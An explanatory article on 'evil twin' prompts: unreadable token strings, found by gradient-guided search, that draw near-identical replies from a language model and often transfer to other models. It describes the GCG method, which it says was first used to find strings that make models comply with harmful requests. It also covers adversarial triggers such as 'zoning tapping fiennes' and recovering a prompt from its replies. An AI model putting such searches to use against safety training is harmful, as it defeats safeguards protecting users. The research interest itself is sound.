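# Gibberish prompts that match natural prompts and transfer across language models

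## What is a gibberish prompt that does the work of a readable one?

A gibberish prompt is a string of words, word pieces and symbols that people cannot read as a sentence but that steers a language model predictably. A computer search produces it, swapping pieces of text in and out until the model behaves in some chosen way. A good example comes from Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*. They started with an ordinary instruction, "Describe the star formation process.", and searched for a different prompt that would draw much the same replies from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model of 2023. The search returned this:

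> Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect

The researchers call such a string the original prompt's "evil twin", or twin for short. Many twins also worked on models that were not used in the search, including commercial ones. This matters because separately trained models that respond to the same unreadable text may have something in common that people haven't noticed.

### Tokens and the probability of a reply

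A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Vicuna's tokenizer, inherited from the Llama models, has 32,000. When Melamed and colleagues removed every token that did not appear in a body of English text, about 15,000 disappeared. So nearly half of the tokens the search can use are foreign word pieces, accented letters and odd symbols, which is why there is Cyrillic in the middle of the star twin. That vocabulary allows around 10<sup>45</sup> different ten-token prompts, hardly any of which are sentences.

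At each step the model takes in all the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get the probability of a whole reply, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(d \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(d_i \mid p, d_1, \dots, d_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the prompt and *d* is a reply of *m* tokens. If a three-token reply has next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. The same calculation works for any reply, including ones the model will almost never write. A prompt's output distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to all possible replies to it.

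A chat model asked twice to describe star formation will usually word its answers differently, so the distribution of possible answers is a better record of what a prompt does than any one answer. The research group's summary page, George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, describes the method as treating a prompt as a distribution over possible answers. Under this method, two prompts are alike to the extent that the model responds to them alike, regardless of how they look.

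Melamed and colleagues measure the likeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL distance), which is zero when two distributions are identical. The star twin lies 4.4 from the original instruction. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 a hundred of Vicuna's replies and asked it to guess the prompt that had produced them. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", lies 16.3 away, though any human reader would judge it closer to the original than the twin is.

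A KL distance measures every difference in the probability of the full reply, so phrasing, length and opening words count along with the subject. GPT-4's question asks for causes where the instruction asks for a description, so a model could answer both correctly but start its answers quite differently. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) cites the star twin as a string that makes models more likely to provide information about star formation than the plain question does, but the KL distance doesn't quite show that.

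### Hard prompts and soft prompts

The star twin is a hard prompt, meaning that it consists of real tokens. A model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent model that handles images and text). The alternative, a soft prompt, is a set of vectors that goes straight into the model without this lookup, so the vectors need not correspond to any token.

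The numbers in a soft prompt can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent can tune them, often with very good results. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested fact retrieval on 15 models from around 2019. On average, the models answered 22% of the questions correctly with handwritten prompts, 33% with gibberish hard prompts and 43% with soft prompts.

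Soft prompts are hard to transfer between models. Models differ in the length of their vectors, and a soft prompt whose vectors are the wrong length can't be used. Even when the lengths match, the same vector need not mean the same thing in both models. Rounding each vector to the nearest real token doesn't solve this, since earlier work found effective soft prompts whose nearest tokens spell out arbitrary text. Researchers therefore usually train a converter, which is a small neural network in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and a linear map in *PromptEmbedder* (2026). But if a converted prompt works on the second model, the converter is partly responsible, so the test is weak evidence of what the two models had in common beforehand.

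Saying that soft prompts are tied to one model is a little too strong, at least within a family of models. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers tuned soft prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B to find objects in images, then loaded them unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The newer model's average detection score rose from 9.9 to 10.7, with 13 datasets improving and 7 getting worse. The same prompts reached 14.7 on the original model, and the researchers estimate that about 17% of the gain carried over.

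A hard prompt needs no conversion, so anyone can paste it into any model that accepts text, including one whose internals are secret. This makes it the only kind that allows a direct test of transfer (a prompt found on one model having its intended effect on another). However, searches tend to join word pieces into non-words such as "slalomgraphers" and "publishedtoon", two examples from the 2023 fact-retrieval study. Because tokenizers differ, a second model may split these at other points and receive the same characters as different tokens. This alone may explain some failures to transfer.

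### Perplexity, or how unreadable is unreadable?

The usual measure of gibberish is perplexity, which expresses how badly a text surprises a language model. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next token as it would be with 50 equally likely options.

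Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, measured the perplexity of fact-retrieval prompts on two sizes of OPT, a family of models from 2022. Human-written prompts averaged about 600 on the smaller model and 400 on the larger, while machine-made ones averaged about 41,000 and 30,000. OPT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so for the smaller model the machine-made prompts were, on average, nearly as unlikely as tokens picked at random. The machine-made prompts also worked better, with the smaller model answering 43% of the questions correctly, against 30% with the human-written ones. One machine-made prompt, for asking which continent a place belongs to, was "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough".

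Perplexity is only a proxy for readability. It measures how improbable a text is under a model, so a legible list of rare surnames would also have high perplexity. There is also no obvious way to compute it for soft prompts, which have no tokens.

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) offers the newest explanation of why searches produce gibberish prompts, which it calls "pseudoprompts". A typical search scores a prompt only by how likely it makes the wanted answer, without considering how likely the prompt itself is as a piece of language. Since unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones, a search that favors neither kind will nearly always land on an unreadable one. *BayesPrompt* proposes counting both probabilities.

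This is persuasive, but their own experiments suggest it is incomplete. Using a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 2024, they added a penalty for unlikely prompts to the usual token-swapping search. Starting from random tokens, the search still returned pseudoprompts. Readable prompts came from a different procedure, which started from a fluent guess and sampled prompts at random in proportion to how well they met both the original goal and the preference for likely text. The result evidently depends on where a search starts and how it moves, as well as on what it rewards.

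### What a search can aim for

Melamed and colleagues wanted to match a whole output distribution. Most other work on gibberish prompts has had a different goal, and the results are easy to confuse.

Much of the research on gibberish prompts looks for prompts that score well on a task. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) had RoBERTa, a 2019 model, judge whether film reviews were positive or negative by filling in a blank after each review. It got 85.2% right with the handwritten lead-in "this movie was" and 91.4% with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The second string was chosen only to make the model more likely to fill in the right word, not to imitate the handwritten prompt or any other.

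Other searches look for a prompt that makes a model produce one particular text. In a 2024 study, Rakotonirina and colleagues took sentences that Pythia-6.9B, a 2023 model, had written in response to ordinary prompts. They then searched for ten-token strings that would make it write the same sentences again, and kept only the strings that reproduced a sentence word for word. One of these strings, which begins "pulls proper Ryan" and includes the token "critics", makes Pythia write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Attacks on a model's safety training often use the same kind of search, with the opening words of a compliant answer as the target.

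"It transfers" means something different in each case. A task prompt transfers if the second model still scores well, and since the answer may be a single word, a great many strings would probably work. A prompt that forces a particular text transfers if the second model produces that text. A twin faces the strictest test, because it should reproduce the full range of replies that the readable prompt gets on the second model. A transferred twin is therefore stronger evidence of something shared between models than a transferred task prompt, provided that the researchers compare the distributions of replies and don't just check whether the answer is on topic.

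The methods for finding these prompts are related. *HotFlip* (2017) fooled text classifiers by changing single characters, using the model's gradients to pick the most damaging change. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended the idea to short phrases that work on any input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and the group noticed that such triggers also worked on other models. Shin and colleagues used the same kind of search to find prompts for useful tasks. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did not use the model's gradients and instead trained a small network to write prompts through trial and reward. Melamed and colleagues described twins in a 2023 preprint, which they presented at a conference in November 2024.

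### Scraps of meaning or shared features

In 2022 two researchers reported that DALL-E 2, an image generator, drew birds when given the words "Apoploe vesrreaitais", as if it had a private vocabulary. According to Melamed and colleagues, the philosopher Raphaël Millière then pointed out that the words resemble *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names of two bird families. On that account, the model had combined pieces of words it had learned, and the prompt seemed mysterious mostly to readers who didn't know the Latin names.

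Something similar may be true of twins. The star twin contains the phrase "of stars". One search for a twin of "When were atomic weapons first used?" started from arbitrary tokens and produced a string containing "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and "использова" (the stem of the Russian verb "to use"). A reader who knows English, Spanish and Russian could make a fair guess at the question. The 2024 study of forced texts also found that some tokens in its strings were at least loosely related in meaning to what the model then wrote.

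But "bundcules" and most of "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" are harder to explain. Such tokens might act through a non-semantic feature, a pattern in the input that reliably changes a model's output but carries no meaning a human would recognise. Deng and colleagues lean toward this explanation. Their gibberish prompts kept working when moved between 2019 models, and they took this as a sign that the models had "grasped shared structures for prompting".

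However, a prompt that works without relevant meaning may not work on other models. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for fluent instructions unrelated to the task. On Qwen3.5-27B, a current model, these averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, against 68% for prompts that a standard optimiser had tuned to each task. Their transfer tests suggested that the effect depended on the particular pairing of model and benchmark. These prompts are readable, so they are a neighbouring case, but they show that a search can exploit a model's own quirks, which gives no reason to expect the resulting prompt to work on a second model.

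Transfer needs an explanation. An unreadable string found on one model can work on another, and this may be because the string keeps fragments of meaning that both models learned from human text, or because the models share features that people do not see.

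## How is such a prompt found, and how close is the match?

Finding a twin requires a measure of how far a candidate prompt is from the original and a way to change the candidate to reduce that distance. Melamed and colleagues measured the distance on replies sampled from the model, and reduced it with a search that other researchers had built to attack models' safety training. Most of the resulting strings are much closer to the original than GPT-4's reconstruction of it, but they are not close enough to be interchangeable with the original. Part of their advantage over GPT-4's reconstructions comes from the comparison method.

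### Measuring the distance between two prompts

Imagine a model that can give only three replies. After the original prompt, the replies have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After a gibberish candidate they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and after a readable paraphrase 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. To get the KL distance, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between each reply's two probabilities and then averages these logarithms, giving each reply the weight it has under the original prompt:

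$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid p^*)\,\log\frac{P(d \mid p^*)}{P(d \mid p)}$$

Here *p*\* is the original prompt, *p* is the candidate and *d* runs over all possible replies. For the gibberish candidate, the sum is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} \approx 0.1116 - 0.0863 + 0 \approx 0.025$$

and for the paraphrase it is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} \approx 0.805 + 0 - 0.220 = 0.585$$

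The paraphrase is about 23 times as far from the original as the gibberish is. Both distances are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

"Distance" is a slightly loose word here, because the result depends on the direction. Measured from the paraphrase to the original, it would be 0.498 instead of 0.585. The direction that Melamed and colleagues chose gives weight only to replies that the original prompt tends to get. Making one of those replies nearly impossible therefore increases a candidate's distance far more than adding new replies does. Suppose a twin gets the original's mix of replies four times out of five, and a recipe for soup the fifth time. Each of the original's replies is then 0.8 times as likely as with the original prompt, and the distance is only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22.

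Nobody can list every reply that a real model might give, so the researchers estimated the sum from a sample. They had the model write *n* replies to the original prompt and averaged the log ratios over those:

$$\hat d_{KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\Big]$$

This only requires placing a sampled reply after each of the two prompts and, in each case, summing the log probabilities the model assigns to the reply's tokens. The model doesn't have to generate any more text.

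The estimate gets more accurate as *n* grows, but it can be far off with a small sample. If ten replies from the three-reply model split 5, 3 and 2, the estimate for the gibberish candidate is 0.025, which is exactly right. If they split 4, 4 and 2, it is −0.026. A true KL distance is never negative, but in this sample the candidate seems to fit the original's behaviour better than the original does. Melamed and colleagues used 100 replies for each prompt.

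### Why the closest prompt is also the likeliest one

The estimate has two parts, and only one of them depends on the candidate. The replies come from the original prompt and stay fixed during the search, so the term log *P*(*d<sub>i</sub>* | *p*\*) is a constant. Dropping a constant doesn't change which candidate comes out lowest. What remains is a loss, meaning a quantity for the search to make as small as possible:

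$$L(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i \mid p)$$

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so making this loss small is the same as making the product of the replies' probabilities large:

$$\arg\min_p \hat d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \arg\min_p L(p) = \arg\max_p \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid p)$$

The right-hand side is the standard statistical method of maximum likelihood, which picks the explanation that makes the observed data most probable. Here the data are the replies and the explanation is a prompt, so searching for a twin means searching for the prompt that makes those replies most probable.

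The formula no longer contains the original prompt, so someone with only the replies and a copy of the model to compute probabilities can run the search without seeing that prompt. (They can't compute the distance itself, which still needs the dropped term.) This is why Melamed and colleagues list privacy among the applications. It also makes their comparison with GPT-4 natural, since GPT-4 also had to guess the prompt from the replies.

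### The search, one token at a time

Ordinary gradient descent would work for a soft prompt but not for a string of tokens, because there is no token halfway between "star" and "galaxy". Testing every single-token change instead would take too much computation. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a ten-token prompt has about 320,000 such changes, and scoring each on 100 replies would take 32 million calculations at each step of the search.

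Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) gets around this by using gradients to guess which swaps are worth testing. GCG was originally used to find strings that make a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. Melamed and colleagues used the same method to rewrite the whole prompt, with a set of 100 ordinary replies from the model itself as the target. With a chat model, the search doesn't change the fixed text that marks where the user's turn starts and ends.

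One step goes as follows:

1. **Compute the gradient.** Inside the model, each token of the prompt starts out as a list of 32,000 numbers, all of them zero except for a single 1 that marks which token it is. Mathematically, nothing stops one from asking how the loss would change if the 1 shrank a little and another entry grew. The gradient answers this for every entry at every position at once. For a swap of token *a* for token *b* at position *i*, the predicted change in the loss is

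$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,a}}$$

2. **Make a shortlist.** At each position, the search keeps the *k* tokens with the most negative gradients, which are the ones that should lower the loss most.

3. **Draw candidates.** It picks replacements at random from the shortlists and builds a set of new prompts, each differing from the current one in a single token.

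4. **Test them.** It runs the model on every new prompt and computes the actual loss over the 100 replies.

5. **Keep the best.** The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current prompt, and the next step begins.

The test in the fourth step is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas a swap replaces one token with a completely different one. Suppose the gradient predicts that one swap will lower the loss by 5 and another by 3. Testing may show that the first raises the loss and the second lowers it. The search therefore uses the gradient to cut hundreds of thousands of options to a manageable number, then uses forward passes (ordinary runs of the model, with no gradients) to choose among them.

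A swap never adds or removes a token, so a twin has as many tokens as the prompt the search began with. Because the search changes one token at a time, it can get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, even when a much better prompt exists several swaps away. In the 2023 preprint, the researchers themselves called the method "rather unstable".

The two accounts of the last step differ slightly. In George Washington University's account, the search replaces a token when this lowers the loss. In the original paper's pseudocode, it takes the best of the tested candidates, even if that candidate is worse than the prompt it replaces. The researchers must have kept track of the best prompt so far, or done something equivalent, because a few of their searches returned the starting prompt unchanged.

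### Warm starts and cold starts

The search can start from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or from a readable guess at the original prompt (a warm start). For warm starts, Melamed and colleagues asked GPT-4 for five guesses each time and picked one at random.

For the star formation instruction, the search started from GPT-4's question "What leads to the creation of new stars?". Token swaps turned this question into the star twin and cut the distance from 16.3 to 4.4. The legible phrase "of stars" in the twin is evidently left over from the question.

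A cold start for the same instruction ended at 5.3, with this:

> stronom hoofnaragotequectionroduction simaterial formed

This match is nearly as close, even though the search started without any readable text. The prompt is also less legible, but "stronom" and "formed" hint at the subject.

### The comparison on 100 prompts

For the main experiment, Melamed and colleagues drew 100 instructions at random from Alpaca, a 2023 collection of instructions for training chat models, and had Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to each. They then ran the searches, measured the distances and counted how often one method came closer to the original than another, splitting ties equally.

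Twins from a warm start beat GPT-4's guess on about 92% of the prompts, and twins from a cold start beat it on about 54%. Warm-start twins beat cold-start twins on 90% of the prompts.

The warm search won 92% of the time, but it started from GPT-4's guess and had direct access to the score used to pick the winner, while GPT-4 could neither see Vicuna's probabilities nor try again. The result shows that token swaps can nearly always bring a readable guess closer to the original. The cold start is a fairer comparison between gibberish and plain English, and its 54 wins in 100 are about what chance would produce.

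The individual results suggest that those two came out even because they tend to fail on different prompts. One instruction asked for the meaning of "I see not the waves but the hand of God". The replies presumably repeat the quotation, so GPT-4 could copy it, and its guess landed 1.2 from the original. The cold search, which would have had to assemble those words one token at a time, ended 36.8 away. Another instruction was "Write a review for a book of your choice." GPT-4's guess was too specific, asking for a review of *The Master and Margarita*, and landed 26.5 away. The cold search ended 3.6 away.

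Twins also vary widely in how closely they match the original prompt. The warm-start twin for "What is a link building?" is "Define link building Sebast (,BU", at a distance of 0.2 from the original. For the statement "I started eating healthier.", the closest twin the warm-start search found was at a distance of 23.9, which is much better than GPT-4's 41.8 but still a poor match.

The method also works on models other than Vicuna. Melamed and colleagues repeated the warm-start search on 100 coding prompts with Phi-2, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2B, three small open models from 2023 and 2024, and got similar results. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) ran the most extensive test in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They used 17 open models of up to three billion parameters, with 1,200 prompts for each model from four datasets. Each search ran for up to 500 steps and stopped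 early if the distance fell to 5. They then discarded every twin whose distance from its original was more than 10.

The number of prompts that survived varied widely between models. For Gemma 2 (2B), 1,156 of 1,200 survived, or 96%, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 only 532 did, or 44%. Both are base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. With that training, the count for the Qwen model rose to 1,079, but it fell for both sizes of Llama 3.2, so the training doesn't explain the difference in general. On some models, the search fails for more than half of the prompts, even by the fairly generous standard of 10 nats.

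### What does a distance of 4.4 mean?

A KL distance is an average of log ratios, so raising *e* to that power turns it back into a ratio. For the star twin, *e*<sup>4.4</sup> is about 81, so a typical reply to the original instruction is about 80 times less likely after the twin than after the instruction itself. "Typical" here refers to the geometric mean, the kind of average that fits ratios. For GPT-4's question about the creation of new stars, the ratio is about 12 million.

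The table sets the twin beside several readable prompts from the same experiment.

| Original prompt | Substitute | KL distance | Typical reply is less likely by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What is the star formation process? | 0.7 | 2 |
| What is the major cause of the ice age? | What was the major cause of the ice age? | 2.2 | 9 |
| Describe the star formation process. | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 | 80 |
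| Calculate 7 times 5. | Calculate 7 multiplied by 5. | 4.7 | 110 |
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 12 million |
| When were atomic weapons first used? | Explain the events of the first ever atomic bombing in Hiroshima in 1945 | 28.3 | 2 trillion |

A factor of 80 is a small difference for a long answer. Such an answer is the product of hundreds of small choices, so any particular wording is extremely improbable under every prompt. For a 200-token reply, a distance of 4.4 works out to 0.022 nats per token. Each token would be about 2% less likely after the twin than after the original if the difference were spread evenly, which no reader would notice.

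But a much worse match could also give a distance of 4.4. Suppose a twin gets exactly the original's mix of replies 1.2% of the time and soup recipes the other 98.8%. Each of the original's replies is then about 80 times less likely than it was with the original prompt, so the KL distance is again 4.4. Nobody thinks the star twin behaves like this, but the KL distance can't rule it out.

One of the researchers' reasons for choosing the KL distance was that it limits a more intuitive measure, the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two prompts give to any set of replies. If it is 0.1, then whatever kind of reply one has in mind (polite ones, wrong ones, ones that mention hydrogen), its frequency can differ by at most ten percentage points between the two prompts. Pinsker's inequality supplies the limit:

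$$\text{total variation} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{KL}}$$

In the three-reply example, the limits are fairly close to the true values. The gibberish candidate's distance of 0.025 limits the total variation to at most 0.11, and the true total variation is 0.10. For the paraphrase, the limit is 0.54 and the true value is 0.40.

Pinsker's inequality is useless at the KL distances of real twins. Total variation can never exceed 1, and the inequality's upper limit on it is already 1 when the KL distance is 2. For the star twin, the limit is 1.48. For the readable question "What is the star formation process?", the inequality guarantees only that no kind of reply differs in frequency by more than 59 percentage points.

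The twin matches the original prompt better than most paraphrases do, but it is not close to an exact match. Finding out whether the replies are on topic requires reading them, which the researchers had GPT-4 do when they tried the twins on other models.

### Why do good paraphrases score so badly?

"Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." is further from "Calculate 7 times 5." than the gibberish is from its own original, even though the answer is 35 either way. The likely reason is that models tend to repeat the question as they answer, so a reply that starts "7 times 5 is" becomes much less likely when the user wrote "multiplied by".

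The formula shows how much such details can cost. Because a reply's probability is a product over its tokens, the KL distance is a sum over them:

$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(d_t \mid p^*, d_1, \dots, d_{t-1})}{P(d_t \mid p, d_1, \dots, d_{t-1})}\right]$$

Each term is conditional on the part of the reply that precedes it. Once a reply reaches "Star formation is the process by which clouds of gas", a model can continue it sensibly whatever the prompt was. The prompt matters most for the first few tokens, when the model has little else to condition on. If an opening has a probability of 0.5 under the original and 0.0001 under the paraphrase, that difference alone adds ln 5,000, or 8.5 nats, to the total, and the rest of the reply may add very little. This probably accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4's question and the star twin. The search could use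 Vicuna's probabilities to pick tokens that make its usual openings more likely, while GPT-4's question was written only to describe the topic.

GPT-4 also sometimes guesses the prompt poorly. The question about atomic weapons asks when they were first used, but GPT-4 turned it into a request for an account of Hiroshima, which should get different replies.

A readable prompt can also match the original very closely. For each of the 100 instructions, the researchers ran three kinds of warm search, each with its own draw from GPT-4's suggestions. For star formation, the draws were "What leads to the creation of new stars?" at 16.3, "Describe the process by which a star is formed." at 13.2, and "What is the star formation process?" at 0.7. The last is far closer to the original than the twin is.

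This weakens the paper's best-known example, because the contrast between 4.4 for gibberish and 16.3 for plain English depends on which of GPT-4's five suggestions was drawn. Scoring all five on the sampled replies and keeping the best would have been easy, and would have given the twins a harder baseline to beat. The twins would probably still have won on most prompts, though on fewer than 92%, since many of GPT-4's suggestions are 10 or more away.

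The example also shows that the search falls far short of the best prompt. It started at 16.3 and stopped at 4.4, while a readable prompt of about the same length scored 0.7.

### Old replies or fresh ones?

The search picks the prompt that makes 100 particular replies most likely. If the researchers then measure the distance on the same 100 replies, the result will tend to be too small, because the prompt is partly fitted to accidents of that sample. In the three-reply model, for example, when the ten sampled replies split 4, 4 and 2, the gibberish candidate makes them more likely than the original prompt does, so a search would choose the gibberish.

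The remedy is to make the final measurement on a fresh sample of replies. Melamed and colleagues did this in an experiment with soft prompts on Pythia-1.4B, a 2023 model, using 100 held-out replies. The soft prompt came closer to the original when the search used more replies, as one would expect if the search overfits small samples. But their description of the twin experiment doesn't mention a held-out set, so the published distances may make the twins seem closer to the original prompts than they are.

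A rough calculation suggests that a ten-token twin's true distance might typically be a nat or two larger than the published one. There are around 10<sup>45</sup> ten-token prompts, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 104. A search can gain at most this many nats by picking the prompt that happens to suit a sample, or about one nat per reply in a sample of 100. The gap could be larger for longer twins, because there are more possible prompts to search, or if the sample misses rare replies.

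An error of that size would not change the main result. For example, it is too small to explain the 12-nat difference between the star twin and GPT-4's question. It matters more for the closest twins, such as the one for link building at 0.2, and for comparisons between methods with similar scores.

Sampling noise shows up in the results. One variant of the search has a win rate of 1% against the original prompts. No prompt can be closer to the original than the original itself, so that 1% must come from ties or errors in the estimate.

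### Attempts at readable twins

Melamed and colleagues also tried to get twins that people could read, in two ways. Both used warm starts.

The first was a fluency penalty. They added a term to the loss that depends on how probable the prompt itself is as a piece of text:

$$L_{\text{fluent}}(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i \mid p) \;-\; \gamma \log P(p)$$

The number γ sets how much fluency affects the loss. The minus sign before it gives gibberish a higher loss, because the logarithm of a probability is negative, and most negative for the least likely strings. With a plus sign, a search that minimises the loss would favour the least fluent prompts.

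The second was to prune the vocabulary so that the search could use only tokens that occur in ordinary English text. This guarantees that no Cyrillic or stray symbols appear, but it doesn't make the tokens form a sentence.

| Search | Beats GPT-4's guess | Beats cold start | Beats plain warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 54% | n/a | 10% |
| Plain warm start | 92% | 90% | n/a |
| Warm start with fluency penalty | 81% | 69% | 30% |
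| Warm start with pruned vocabulary | 94% | 92% | 56% |

The fluency penalty made the match worse, and the plain warm start did better on 70% of prompts. The researchers tried values of γ from 0.01 to 1 and found that more probable prompts reproduced the original's behaviour less well. They chose 0.05 for the main comparison.

Pruning made little difference. It beat the plain warm start 56 times in 100, which could easily be luck, especially as the two searches began from separate draws of GPT-4's suggestions. In principle pruning can't help, since every prompt in the smaller vocabulary is also available in the larger one. Since it did no harm, the foreign word pieces and odd symbols in the other twins aren't essential for a close match on Vicuna.

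Neither method reliably produced readable text. With the fluency penalty, the twin of the atomic weapons question was "createdhöokercussionгда when atomic weapons född used", at 0.7. It is an excellent match and includes half of the original question, but nobody would call it fluent. With the pruned vocabulary, "Name five common sources of air pollution" became this, at 1.9:

> Fif Ot sources of air pollifiers

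That prompt is quite easy to follow. It also matches better than GPT-4's "List common sources of air pollution", which scores 3.1, presumably because "Fif" conveys the number five, which GPT-4's version leaves out.

Some searches returned readable prompts, but only because they ended where they started. The pruned search for star formation began at "What is the star formation process?", found no improvement, and returned the same question. All three warm searches for "Calculate 7 times 5." returned their starting prompt, "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5."

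Despite the trade-off, a prompt can be both readable and a close match. The original prompt is readable and its distance is zero, so it does better than any twin on both counts. For a small enough γ, a search that could find the true minimum of the penalised loss would return the original or something at least as good. The actual searches miss it because they change one token at a time, and the route from GPT-4's guess to the original instruction usually passes through prompts that score worse than either.

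## Do these prompts work on models they were not found on?

These prompts often work on other models, at least on chat models from 2023 and 2024. Two research groups found unreadable strings on small open models and got sensible answers with them from larger models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. However, both groups' strings contain many recognisable words, and those words alone could often be enough for a model to produce a sensible answer. Only one of the groups measured how well models respond to just those words.

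### One hundred twins on fourteen models

Melamed and colleagues used warm starts to find 100 twins on Vicuna-7B (the source model). They then gave the twins to Vicuna-7B and 13 other chat models (the target models).

GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 3 by how well it answered the original, readable prompt. A 3 meant the response answered the prompt faithfully, a 2 meant it got the general idea, and a 1 meant it was completely wrong.

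| Model | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| Vicuna-7B (source) | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 5 | 24 | 71 |
| mistral-small | 21 | 12 | 67 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 7 | 28 | 64 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 31 | 6 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| mistral-medium | 16 | 30 | 54 |
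| mistral-tiny | 24 | 22 | 53 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 28 | 19 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

(Four of the rows add up to 99.)

On every target model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the twins got the top grade. Nobody had adjusted the twins for any of these models, and several split text into tokens differently from Vicuna. GWU's *Prompts to Large Language Models Have Evil Twins*, a news item from the researchers' university, suggests there may be "some higher level shared representation of prompts" across models.

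### How can a target beat the source?

Gemini Pro got the top grade on 75 of the 100 prompts and Vicuna-7B on 71, even though the search had fitted every twin to Vicuna. That difference is well within chance, and Gemini also failed completely more often and had a slightly lower average grade (2.58 against 2.64). So there is no good evidence that the twins work better on Gemini, but it is surprising that they don't work clearly worse.

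The most likely explanation is that the grade depends both on how much of the original request a model recovers from the twin and on how well it answers. Gemini Pro is a stronger model than Vicuna-7B, so it may recover less but make up for it with better answers. The result for Llama2-7b-chat fits this explanation. It and Vicuna-7B are both fine-tuned versions of the same Llama 2 model, so if the twins relied on quirks of Vicuna's weights, they would probably do especially well on Llama2-7b-chat. But it got 64 top grades, fewer than Gemini.

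Separating the two factors requires grades for each model's answers to the original prompts, which the paper doesn't give. Getting 75 top grades with the twins would be a small loss for a model that gets 80 with the readable prompts, but a loss of a quarter for one that gets 100. The answers to the readable prompts probably wouldn't all have earned a 3, since one prompt is just the statement "I started eating healthier." and it isn't obvious what a faithful answer to that would be.

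The table also doesn't show which twins succeeded on which models. The 62 twins that got the top grade on GPT-4 and the 71 that got it on Vicuna could have as few as 33 in common. At least four twins got the top grade on Gemini but not on Vicuna, the source model. Calling this transfer is odd, because those twins did not fully work on the model they were found on.

The low scores are hard to interpret too. The Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models got very few 2s, between 5 and 8 each. This would happen if they tended either to answer properly or to reply that they couldn't understand the message. A model that asks what the user meant presumably gets a 1, even if it could have made a good guess. The paper doesn't break down the failures, but some of Claude 3 Haiku's 59 complete failures may be requests for clarification.

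### On topic or the same distribution?

The grade is a much looser test than the KL distance. By KL distance, GPT-4's question about the creation of new stars is a poor match for the star formation instruction, but a good answer to it would probably get a 3. The transfer test therefore shows that many twins get an appropriate answer from other models, but not that they produce the same output distribution as the readable prompt on those models.

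Outsiders can't compute the KL distance for closed models such as Gemini Pro, because they can't look up the probability of an arbitrary reply. In a separate experiment, Melamed and colleagues computed it for different sizes of Pythia, which is possible because those models are open.

In the transfer test, GPT-4 wrote the guesses from which the searches started, was one of the 14 models tested, and graded all the responses, including its own. It gave its own answers fewer top grades than Gemini's, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself much. Still, a human check on a sample of the grades would have helped.

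### Words left over from the warm start

The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil." is this:

> Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno

The search started from GPT-4's question "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" It kept "aerate soil" and added "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". So the twin contains every important word of the original except "name", and a reader who knew a little Hungarian could answer it.

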